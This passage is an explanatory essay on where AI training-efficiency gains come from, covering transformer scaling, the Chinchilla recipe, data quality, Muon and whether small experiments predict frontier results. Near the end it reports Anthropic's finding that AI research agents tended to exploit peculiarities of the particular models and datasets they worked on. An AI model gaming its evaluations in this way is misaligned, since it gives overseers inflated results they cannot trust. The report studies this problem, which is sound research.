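Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular innovations. They began with ablations on a very small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In an ablation, researchers replace one component of a model with an older version, retrain the model and compare how much compute the two models need to reach the same loss.

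Most of the gains were modest. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from normalizing the signal (rescaling it to a standard range) before each layer's calculation instead of after it. A modern optimizer gave a 1.67-fold gain over the simplest one, and a newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. A newer activation function, the simple operation a network applies between its matrix multiplications, gave a 1.17-fold gain. Different schedules for adjusting training step size changed efficiency by less than 5 percent.

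Multiplying the gains measured for individual changes exaggerates progress. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes together, efficiency fell only 1.33-fold, although the separate results implied a 3.55-fold fall. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. A list of published improvements, each tested against the latest model, can therefore make researchers seem more productive than they were.

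The group also compared its modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time and was standard before the transformer. At this small scale, all the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain.

Some innovations were too hard to test in such small models, so the group took estimates from other studies. These were about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word), 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and at most 3-fold for better data. Multiplied together, these gains come to slightly less than 10-fold. Including the gains from the ablations brings the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

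### How a small difference in exponent becomes a large multiplier

Gundlach and colleagues then checked whether the gains grew with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve for each design to the lowest loss it reached with a given amount of compute. From every loss they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. For an LSTM, the remaining loss was 39.7·C^(−0.067), where C is training compute in FLOP. For a transformer with components from around 2017, it was 74.9·C^(−0.089).

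The exponents differ by only 0.022, but the effect on compute is large. With 10^16 FLOP, the transformer's remaining loss is 2.82. An LSTM reaches the same loss when 39.7·C^(−0.067) = 2.82, which takes about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or 14 times as much. Repeating the calculation for larger runs gives these figures:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's remaining loss | LSTM's remaining loss | Compute an LSTM needs to match the transformer |
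|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.82 | 3.36 | 14× |
| 10^18 | 1.87 | 2.47 | 62× |
| 10^20 | 1.24 | 1.81 | 280× |
| 10^22 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1,300× |

The transformer is a scale-dependent innovation, because each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the multiplier. The multiplier is proportional to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33. The difference in loss between the two designs hardly changes from row to row, but the curves flatten as compute grows, so an LSTM needs far more extra compute to make up the same difference.

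The changes since 2017 affected the slope much less. The modern transformer's exponent was 0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the combined gain from these changes as constant. Even this small difference in slope would matter if it persisted, because the fitted curves imply a gain of about 1.1-fold at 10^16 FLOP and 2-fold at 10^22.

The other important scale-dependent change was the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022. Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised a developer with ten times the compute to make its model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study found that model size and text should grow about equally. The efficiency gain from switching to the Chinchilla recipe is small for small runs and grows with scale. A formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues puts it at 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about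 18-fold at 10^24. This assumes that developers followed the first recipe and then switched to the second, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

The group estimated the combined gain for a model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the compute of a notable model in 2023. Replacing LSTMs with transformers sized by the older recipe gives a 352-fold gain, switching to the Chinchilla recipe gives 3.7-fold, and everything else, including mixture-of-experts, gives 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes, which are scale-dependent, account for 88 percent of it in logarithmic terms. This leaves a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

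### How firm the total is

The total is much less certain than the share. In an abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues put it at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The estimate changes easily because it relies on extending the curves far beyond the experiments, which Ho notes went no higher than about 10^18 FLOP. In the group's sensitivity test, making the difference between the exponents 25 percent smaller or larger changed the total to 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the measured range. Better-tuned LSTMs might also scale better, since few researchers have studied how to scale them.

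The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total throughout this test. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers scale better than LSTMs. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence against a constant multiplier conclusive. Ho is more cautious about relying on one set of small experiments, but he agrees that scale dependence probably explains a large part of the gains he measured.

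If so, the measured pace of progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Suppose a company trains larger mixture-of-experts transformers every year without improving its methods. Its efficiency appears to grow 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the eight-month halving time mostly results from this kind of comparison. One commenter replied that Ho and colleagues had models of different sizes from the same years, which should in principle let them separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. In practice, compute rose so steadily over time that the effects of date and compute can hardly be separated in the data.

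Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate progress with and without growth in compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the path that training compute actually took, doubling about every 7 months. For a developer whose runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. The switch to the transformer accounts for almost all of the 155-fold gain, so a developer who already had the transformer and never trained a larger model would have gained very little from later innovations.

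### Innovations the study leaves out

Mixture-of-experts models may have raised training efficiency by much more than a factor of two. In these models, parts of each layer consist of many blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters without more arithmetic per token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted scaling laws to over 300 trained models and correctly predicted that a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters would be more than seven times as efficient as a standard model. According to Forethought, that study found a 7-fold gain for runs of 10^22 FLOP, and another found a 20-fold gain for runs of 10^20 FLOP. Within each study, the gain grows with compute.

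Replacing 2-fold with 7-fold would raise the total to nearly 12,000-fold and the scale-dependent share to about 97 percent, and would shrink the missing factor from 6.5 to less than 2. But Gundlach and colleagues say that better recipes for choosing the number of experts came after the period they studied. Those recipes cannot explain the efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues measured in models from 2023 or earlier, so the 7-fold figure applies mainly to later progress.

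One critic of Byrnes's essay listed about 15 methods that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. These include Muon, an optimizer that the critic credits with about a twofold gain, and MLA, DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention. One of Gundlach's co-authors answered that these methods are important, but that the study covered only methods up to 2023 to match the period of the earlier estimate.

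The cutoff also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to these models improved performance about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute. Forethought thinks the reinforcement learning used to train them probably depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reward it for succeeding, but no one has measured how the gain changes with compute. Findings about pretraining up to 2023 are therefore weak evidence about progress since then.

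Counting FLOP also leaves out a lot of engineering. FlashAttention makes attention run two to four times as fast without changing its arithmetic, so its compute multiplier is 1. Published training runs from 2019 to 2025 used between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' theoretical capacity, with no clear upward trend. Engineers had to keep finding improvements just to prevent that percentage from falling, because clusters grew from a few chips to tens of thousands and each expansion created new delays in moving data between them. This work made larger training runs possible, so some of the measured growth in compute was also the result of research labor.

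### Better data

Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. He considers their designs and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3 having more training text, and text much closer to the tasks people care about. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell human-written training examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge says he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence, and he proposes a test: training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

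Patel and Han later ran an experiment of this kind for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and the datasets from pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered collection from across the web. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10^19 FLOP, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Better data improved training efficiency 12-fold, and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

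The gains from the recipe and the data do not simply multiply either. Their product would be a 44-fold gain, but upgrading both raised efficiency by 57 percent a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older Reddit collection, probably because the benchmarks test little of that material.

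Filtering may matter less at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, but a large model can learn from almost everything, and heavy filtering leaves it with too little text to train on. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped when compute was limited, but not filtering worked best when there was enough compute. Patel and Han also suspect that model improvements contribute more in larger runs, since many of them keep training stable as models and clusters grow. Both effects would reduce the advantage of data improvements over model improvements, so Patel and Han's 12-fold figure may be a poor guide to frontier training runs.

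Better data probably explains little of the 22,000-fold estimate. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict particular collections of text, and Byrnes argues that better training data helps only slightly with that. It helps much more on benchmarks that test knowledge and reasoning. Better data therefore explains more of the improvement on practical tasks than of the fall in loss, much of which comes from scale dependence. Ho thinks both matter but is not sure that they together explain all the progress he sees. For instance, capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

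In 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 1/600 of what GPT-2 cost to train in 2019. Byrnes guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8, cheaper hardware 6, better learning methods 5 and engineering optimizations 2.5. If that split is right, better learning methods contributed less than either data or hardware.

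The data view has mixed implications for whether labor or compute limits progress. Much of the work on web text consists of writing a filter, training small models on the filtered text and checking whether they improve. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's comment that automated researchers could simply test changes like these. If tests on small models are reliable, abundant AI labor could speed up this work a great deal. However, researchers have mostly been refining the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much they can improve it.

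Other ways to improve training data require different inputs. Expert-written examples require money and specialists outside the company, while synthetic data requires inference compute. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can make training look far more efficient than it is. In an early case that Ho cites, a distilled model kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of the original's training compute. But the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the original model, which had to exist before it could be distilled.

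### Sorting innovations by scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already tried to separate innovations that need large amounts of compute from those that help at any scale. It classified seven well-known innovations, mainly using figures from the papers that introduced them. It classed the transformer, mixture-of-experts and two methods that simplify attention as compute-dependent, and layer normalization, rotary position encoding (a way of representing word order) and FlashAttention as compute-independent. The compute-dependent group had much larger gains, including 20- to 50-fold for the transformer.

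They then trained models of two sizes to check the classification. Values below 1 in this table mean that the change made training less efficient:

| Change | Classification | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | At 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
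| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods improved as the models grew, but only to about the break-even point. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost much of their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, they would contribute almost nothing to a frontier model. It may not continue, because it is based on only two model sizes, and stopping the runs after about a twelfth of the usual training favors changes that speed up early learning. Still, the results fit the classification less well than Sanderson and colleagues suggest, since a compute-independent method should give about the same gain at both sizes.

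Researchers also disagree about how to classify mixture-of-experts. Sanderson and colleagues consider it compute-dependent, with a 7- to 11-fold gain, whereas Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant twofold gain. The larger estimate is based partly on a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with a Llama model of similar ability, but those models also differed in many other ways.

### Needing compute to benefit and needing it to discover

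The studies above measure how much an innovation saves at different amounts of training compute, but researchers could still have discovered it in a much smaller run. Sanderson and colleagues classify innovations by the amount of compute at which they bring the largest benefits, and note that small experiments may often be the first to identify a compute-dependent one. Even if nearly all past gains were scale-dependent, that would not show that a shortage of experimental compute had held back their discovery.

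The transformer is the most important example. By Sanderson and colleagues' figures, the original versions used between 3 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, at least several hundred times less than a notable model in 2023. They matched translation systems that had used 20 to 50 times as much compute. The researchers evidently needed the right idea much more than a large test. Someone who sees compute as the limit could count the original runs as near-frontier experiments, since they were large for 2017, but on Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the transformer has a 14-fold advantage at only 10^16 FLOP, a hundredth or less of what the original versions used.

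The Chinchilla recipe is harder to credit to either labor or compute. Its gain was only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, so it would have been easy to miss in a small comparison. Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 partly because it mattered little before training runs became huge, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs. Later studies traced the original mistake to three causes: the models were small, some parameters were left out of the count, and every model had the same warm-up period (the gradual start to training). Compute helped people find the error, but more careful research could have fixed the last two causes without larger runs and might have found the error sooner.

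Forethought argues that large runs also make scale-dependent innovations easier to recognize. Researchers usually compare a barely tuned new method with an old one refined over years. That comparison can hide a small gain, but a very large one is visible even when the new method is poorly implemented. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, a badly built one might still beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one. Growth in compute can therefore make up for poor research taste. With fixed compute, finding the next such method would require more skill or more patient testing, both forms of labor that AI systems might supply.

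A company that found such a method might still have to wait for enough training compute to get the full benefit. Gundlach and colleagues' results therefore suggest a limit from training compute more directly than a shortage of chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show with a simple model that capabilities could stagnate if better algorithms helped only in ever larger training runs.

They also suggest that researchers may have found large-scale methods because they were looking for them. Companies expected next year's training run to be several times larger, so they had little reason to develop a method useful only at this year's size. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that get more out of runs of a fixed size, as university groups with few chips already do to some extent.

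This explanation is harder to rule out because of how Gundlach and colleagues chose which innovations to test. They tested components of today's standard transformers, which developers kept because they work in large models, so methods that help only in small runs would mostly be missing. They estimate that efficiency at 10^16 FLOP may have risen only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware over ten years. The 20-fold estimate may be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve if small runs were their main goal. However, university researchers have long had reason to make small runs more efficient, and no one has shown that they found much larger gains.

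Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide because today's training runs are so much larger. If each increase in scale makes new kinds of improvement possible, a company with fixed compute in 2026 could search among methods that would have been useless in 2017. Scale dependence could count for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on how many such methods there are.

Patel and Han's experiment comes closest to directly measuring progress at fixed training compute. They found a 57 percent annual gain at 10^19 FLOP, about half the threefold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, although the two studies measured different abilities. The gain came from public recipes and datasets whose developers were mostly trying to build larger models, and does not include synthetic data, reinforcement learning or anything that companies kept secret.

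## Whether small experiments predict results at frontier scale

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute in DeepSeek-V4's final run. If tests that small reliably showed what works at the frontier, a company could run about a million of them with the compute needed for one full-size test, and the supply of chips would hardly limit research. If they didn't, the company would need near-frontier experiments, and it has enough compute for only a few of those. Much of the dispute about labor and compute depends on how reliably small experiments predict frontier results.

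Whitfill and Wu's factor x would be a million in the first case and close to 1 in the second. They point out that a fixed x, whatever its value, changes neither their estimate of σ nor the conditions for an intelligence explosion, so a very large x does not by itself settle the dispute in favor of labor. Today's pace of progress already reflects today's x, so progress can escape the limit set by compute only if x rises.

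The CES formula shows the difference. The table below uses equal weights, a ρ of −0.2 and a fixed stock of chips, and measures compute in near-frontier experiments:

| How x changes | Pace with 10× labor | With 1,000× | With 1,000,000× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| Rises tenfold once | 10 | 60 | 200 | 320 |
| Rises with the square root of labor | 5.4 | 130 | 10,000 | none |

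A single tenfold improvement in x raises the ceiling tenfold, but it only postpones the bottleneck. The company faces the same shortage of experiments once its research labor grows another tenfold. If research labor doubled every month, as the work of OpenAI's agents recently did, that would take a little over three months. A thousandfold improvement would delay the shortage by only ten months. In the last row, AI researchers keep finding better ways to extrapolate, and the ceiling disappears.

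x also rises if informative tests stay the same size while training runs grow. A test of 10^21 FLOP is a thousandth of a run of 10^24 FLOP, but a ten-thousandth of a run of 10^25. Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute version in effect assumes that x grows in this way.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider the question unsettled. They note that small experiments may reveal little about ever larger training runs, but that researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments and could plausibly get better at it.

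### How researchers extrapolate

The oldest method is to fit a scaling law. Researchers train several small models of increasing size with the same recipe, fit a curve such as L(C) = A/C^α + E to their final losses, and use it to estimate the loss at a larger amount of compute, C. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, while A and α describe how the rest falls as C grows. Kaplan and colleagues did this for language models in 2020. The Chinchilla study later corrected a mistake in their work, which shows that a curve can fit small models well and still mislead people planning large ones.

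These curves can still predict loss at much larger scales. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) reports that the developers of a 67-billion-parameter model accurately predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But choosing between two recipes is harder than predicting how well one will do, because when their curves are close together, a small error in either can reverse the choice.

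Researchers also have to transfer hyperparameters, the settings they choose before a run. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The best learning rate changes with model size, and no company can afford to try dozens of values in frontier runs. In 2022, Yang and colleagues introduced μTransfer, a method for finding good settings on a small model and converting them for a large one.

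The conversion is based on the requirement that each training step change a layer's output by about the same amount at any width. Each output is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. With AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, a step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate. These changes tend to move the sum in the same direction, so doubling the number of inputs doubles the change in the output, and halving the learning rate cancels this. A team that found the best learning rate at a width of 256 would divide it by 16 for a width of 4,096.

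Small mistakes in hyperparameters such as the learning rate can ruin a comparison between training methods, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, give an example in which loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), so a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to roughly a 40 percent difference in compute (0.02 divided by 0.05). A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore hide a real 30 percent saving in compute, and a badly tuned baseline can make a worthless method look good.

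### Faster code and better data

Small tests work best for changes that make code faster without changing what it calculates. An engineer can time a new routine for multiplying matrices on a single chip and check that the answers are still right. A frontier run uses the same routine repeatedly, so most of the saving carries over. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of a language model by 1 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes similar work, in which each new Claude model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in a year. Code that runs finished models is equally easy to test. But a test on one chip won't reveal delays that arise only when thousands of chips exchange data.

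Predictions about training data are harder to check because a company usually trains a large model only on the data it chose, so it never learns whether the data it rejected would have been better. To test such predictions, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on each of 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They ran each combination three times, though they cut some of the repeat runs short. They then measured how often small models' results correctly predicted which of two collections would give the billion-parameter model higher scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

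Models with 150 million parameters were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also trained on proportionally less text, so each used about 2 percent of the compute of a large model. A company could make about 44 small comparisons with the compute needed for one large one. An answer that is right 80 percent of the time carries about 0.28 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a certain answer, so the 44 small comparisons provide about as much information as 12 large ones. By this rough measure, x is 12. It may be higher in practice, because many of the mistakes probably involve collections that are almost equally good.

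Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating scaling laws from several model sizes, and none beat simply ranking the datasets at one size with the same compute. Scaling laws should have an advantage because they can predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, but errors in fitting the curves probably canceled it out.

Another improvement came from changing how researchers train the small models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared how small and large models ranked different datasets. With ordinary learning rates, the correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order. With much smaller learning rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three small-model designs. Each test used no more compute than before, so the research had raised x, although it took more than 20,000 training runs.

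*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) suggests a limit to how small the test models can be. Changes in training data usually affected small and large models in similar ways, even when the small models' answers were no better than guesses. But models 370 times smaller than the large model tended to predict its results poorly.

Rankings can also reverse across a much smaller difference in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how many times to repeat a limited amount of text in training. For a model with 35 million parameters, repeating text derived from Wikipedia 36 times gave a lower loss than repeating it 24 times. With 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139, which is about five times the improvement DeepSeek found in its preliminary tests of hyper-connections. Larger models memorize repeated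 text more easily, which may explain the reversal. A company running out of good text therefore can't assume that the best number of repetitions for a small model will also be best for a larger one.

Even the largest models in DataDecide used 7 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/14,000 of DeepSeek-V4's final run. The data studies are therefore good evidence that results from small models can predict results from somewhat larger ones, but weak evidence about the frontier. The finding that filtering helps less as compute grows is one reason to expect some of the dataset rankings to change at frontier scale.

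### Optimizers

It can be hard to tell whether an improvement really fades with scale. One example is Muon, the optimizer that DeepSeek-V4 uses. The optimizer AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate what the model learns. Muon did much better than AdamW in small models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that this advantage shrank when their company, Moonshot AI in China, trained larger models on more text.

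The group found two problems. First, some weights kept growing during long runs, beyond the range that the chips' number format could represent precisely. Weight decay, which pulls each weight slightly toward zero at every step, solved this. In a test on a model with 800 million parameters, Muon learned faster at first without weight decay but reached a lower loss with it. The second problem, which was visible in the mathematics, was that updates shrink as models get wider, because the typical size of a Muon update for a matrix with A rows and B columns is √(1/max(A,B)). Multiplying the updates by √max(A,B) cancels the effect.

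After both changes, Muon needed about 52 percent as much compute as AdamW. Moonshot then used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. This also took engineering that a small test would not have required. AdamW can update different parts of a matrix on different chips, but Muon needs the whole matrix, so Moonshot wrote code to gather the pieces before each update.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, doubted that such large gains were real. They compared eleven optimizers, tuning each separately by changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped. Much of the reported advantage over AdamW came from tuning AdamW poorly. In one widely copied recipe, a better learning rate alone made AdamW almost twice as fast. Muon's remaining advantage shrank as models grew, and a curve fitted to 16 runs predicted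 that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues reached a different result three months later by working out how Muon's learning rate and weight decay should change with model size:

| Study | Model sizes | Muon's speedup at the smallest size | At the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | 2× | 2× |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.13 to 1.2 billion | 1.3 to 1.4× | 1.1× |
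| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | 1.4× | 1.4× |

When Qiu and colleagues scaled the settings incorrectly, the speedup quickly disappeared. They suspect that poor settings for the larger models explain most of the disagreement between earlier studies. Wen and colleagues had also extrapolated settings from smaller models. The check they describe, a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, found that the extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best, but it was for AdamW. A slightly wrong setting for Muon could have produced the decline they saw.

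Some gains seem to fade at larger scale. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), optimizers that use only the sign of each update beat AdamW in small models with large batches, but lost their advantage at 720 million parameters. The original Muon optimizer also got worse as models grew, while a revised version, D-Muon, performed consistently across sizes.

The amount of training text, like model size, can reverse a ranking. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Muon was best with up to four times as much text as the Chinchilla recipe recommends, but that two rivals overtook it at eight times. The loss curves of different optimizers could also cross several times within a run. Stopping experiments early, one way abundant labor might save compute, would therefore sometimes have led researchers to pick the wrong optimizer.

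Several companies have since used Muon in very large models. Besides DeepSeek-V4, these include Moonshot's Kimi K2, listed in *MeqMuon* (2026), and Zhipu AI's GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model listed by the PyTorch software project. The companies' choices suggest that the prediction of a disadvantage at 7 billion parameters was wrong, at least for a well-adjusted Muon. But this is weaker evidence than a full-size comparison, since they may have chosen Muon partly because it takes less memory than AdamW.

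Both sides can draw on this history. Moonshot had to train larger models to notice that the advantage was shrinking. But the remedies came largely from analysis, and with them, the results of small tests predicted those of larger ones much better.

### Architectures

For changes in model design, small runs seem better at revealing gains than failures. The transformer's better scaling exponent is already visible in small models, and smaller runs predicted the gain from mixture-of-experts in a larger one. But the instability of hyper-connections appeared only in DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter run. A frontier run costs so much that a company may want a large test of every new design just to rule out such failures.

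A company can test many changes in one large run. Suppose it combines sixteen changes that worked in small models. If the large run succeeds, that one test is enough for all sixteen. If it fails because of one change, four more large runs can identify that change, provided each run halves the number of candidates. The number of large runs therefore doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of ideas, although this method works less well when changes interact or several of them are faulty.

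### Reinforcement learning

Until recently, researchers had no established way to predict the results of large reinforcement learning runs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on the problem. They trained models on mathematics problems, regularly tested them on 1,000 problems held back from training, and fitted this curve to the share they solved:

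R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the share the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling this share approaches with unlimited training, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

The formula shows how a short test can favor the wrong method. Suppose two methods start at 20 percent and B is 1 for both. The first has a ceiling of 50 percent and reaches half of its gain after 1,000 chip-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60 percent but needs 4,000 chip-hours to reach half of its gain. After 1,000 chip-hours, the first method leads by 35 percent to 28. They are tied at 8,000 chip-hours, and after 100,000 the second leads by 58 percent to 50.

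Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern in practice. Training with fewer problems per step gave better results at first but worse results later. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer, instead of 14,000, slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. They address this by comparing fitted curves instead of early scores. In their largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

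These predictions succeeded, but they extended only to two or three times the compute, far short of a thousand times. Researchers also predicted the later part of each run from its earlier part, with the same model throughout. Predictions from a small model to a large one may be much less accurate. The mixture-of-experts model outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so the results depend heavily on the starting model.

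*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that extrapolating to twice the compute was highly reliable for mathematics but more variable for coding and planning, even though the curves fitted the earlier results almost perfectly. It also notes that performance levels off only late in training, after most runs with limited compute have ended. Before that point, curves with very different ceilings can fit the same results, so a short run may not show which method has the higher ceiling.

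Reinforcement learning has so far taken much less compute than pretraining, which makes large tests more feasible. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, or 3.75 percent of the compute for pretraining. That advantage is shrinking, since OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1.

### Abilities that small models lack

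A small test can't directly show whether a change improves an ability that small models don't have. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on a difficult benchmark may stay at the level of guessing until models reach a certain size. If every small model scores zero on a set of programming problems, researchers can't use the scores to tell which training data is better for programming.

Better measurement solves part of this problem. Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. This probability can rise long before the model gets anything right. On two coding benchmarks, using it raised the accuracy of predictions from small models from about chance to 80 percent. It also made predictions more than 80 percent accurate on several knowledge and reasoning benchmarks with a ten-thousandth of the target model's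 compute. For these benchmarks, x could be in the thousands.

The same measure didn't help with two mathematics benchmarks, where small models still predicted the larger model's accuracy little better than chance. So x depends on the ability being tested as well as on the kind of change. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) looks for better measures, using models with as few as 4 million parameters. None of these studies covers abilities such as working on a software project for days, which matter most for automating research.

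Small experiments have a more basic problem with reinforcement learning, which needs a model that sometimes succeeds at its task. Forethought adds that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Researchers can start from an existing large model instead of pretraining one for each test, but each attempt the model makes then takes more compute.

### A method that AI agents found

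In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had done research on small models and that people had then tried the result on a large one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one 0.5 billion, which kept each training run under two hours. On a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers, the agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two researchers who had tuned existing methods.

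The group then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. The method corrects the weak model's mistakes partly by checking how strongly the large model prefers one answer to another, and Sonnet 4's measured preferences were too weak to be useful. The researchers suspect they measured these preferences badly, because they made the model choose between A and B without letting it reason first.

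It is unclear how much of the failure was due to scale, because the trial changed the model, the data and the training system together. The agents' methods didn't always transfer to new tasks at the original size either. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. The group also tried only one method on Sonnet 4, and a better one might have transferred. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the method they tried as the agents' most effective, but the technical report gives it a score of 0.78, well below the best.

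Anthropic concluded that its agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with. Abundant labor could make this problem worse. If AI researchers test 1,000 worthless changes and random error is typically 1 point, the best change will appear to improve results by about 3 points. Repeating the test would expose this error, but it would not expose a method that works only because of some peculiarity of small models. The more ideas researchers try on the same small model, the more such methods they will find. Anthropic suggests having agents test their ideas on several datasets and types of task. Varying the size of the model would also help.

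### Whether extrapolation can keep improving

In several of these results, research raised x. Better learning rates made small models more reliable for judging data, better measures made coding ability more predictable, and better scaling rules preserved Muon's advantage in larger models. AI researchers could look for many more such improvements, doing much of the work on small models.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* points out that experiments on small models alone can't establish whether their results hold for large ones, so someone has to check at a larger size. But a company doesn't need a separate check for every idea. For example, once it has confirmed that a rule for converting learning rates between model sizes works in a large model, it can use the rule in thousands of small experiments. If the company's stock of chips stops growing, its largest training runs will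 probably stop growing too, and it won't have to keep confirming old rules at new sizes.

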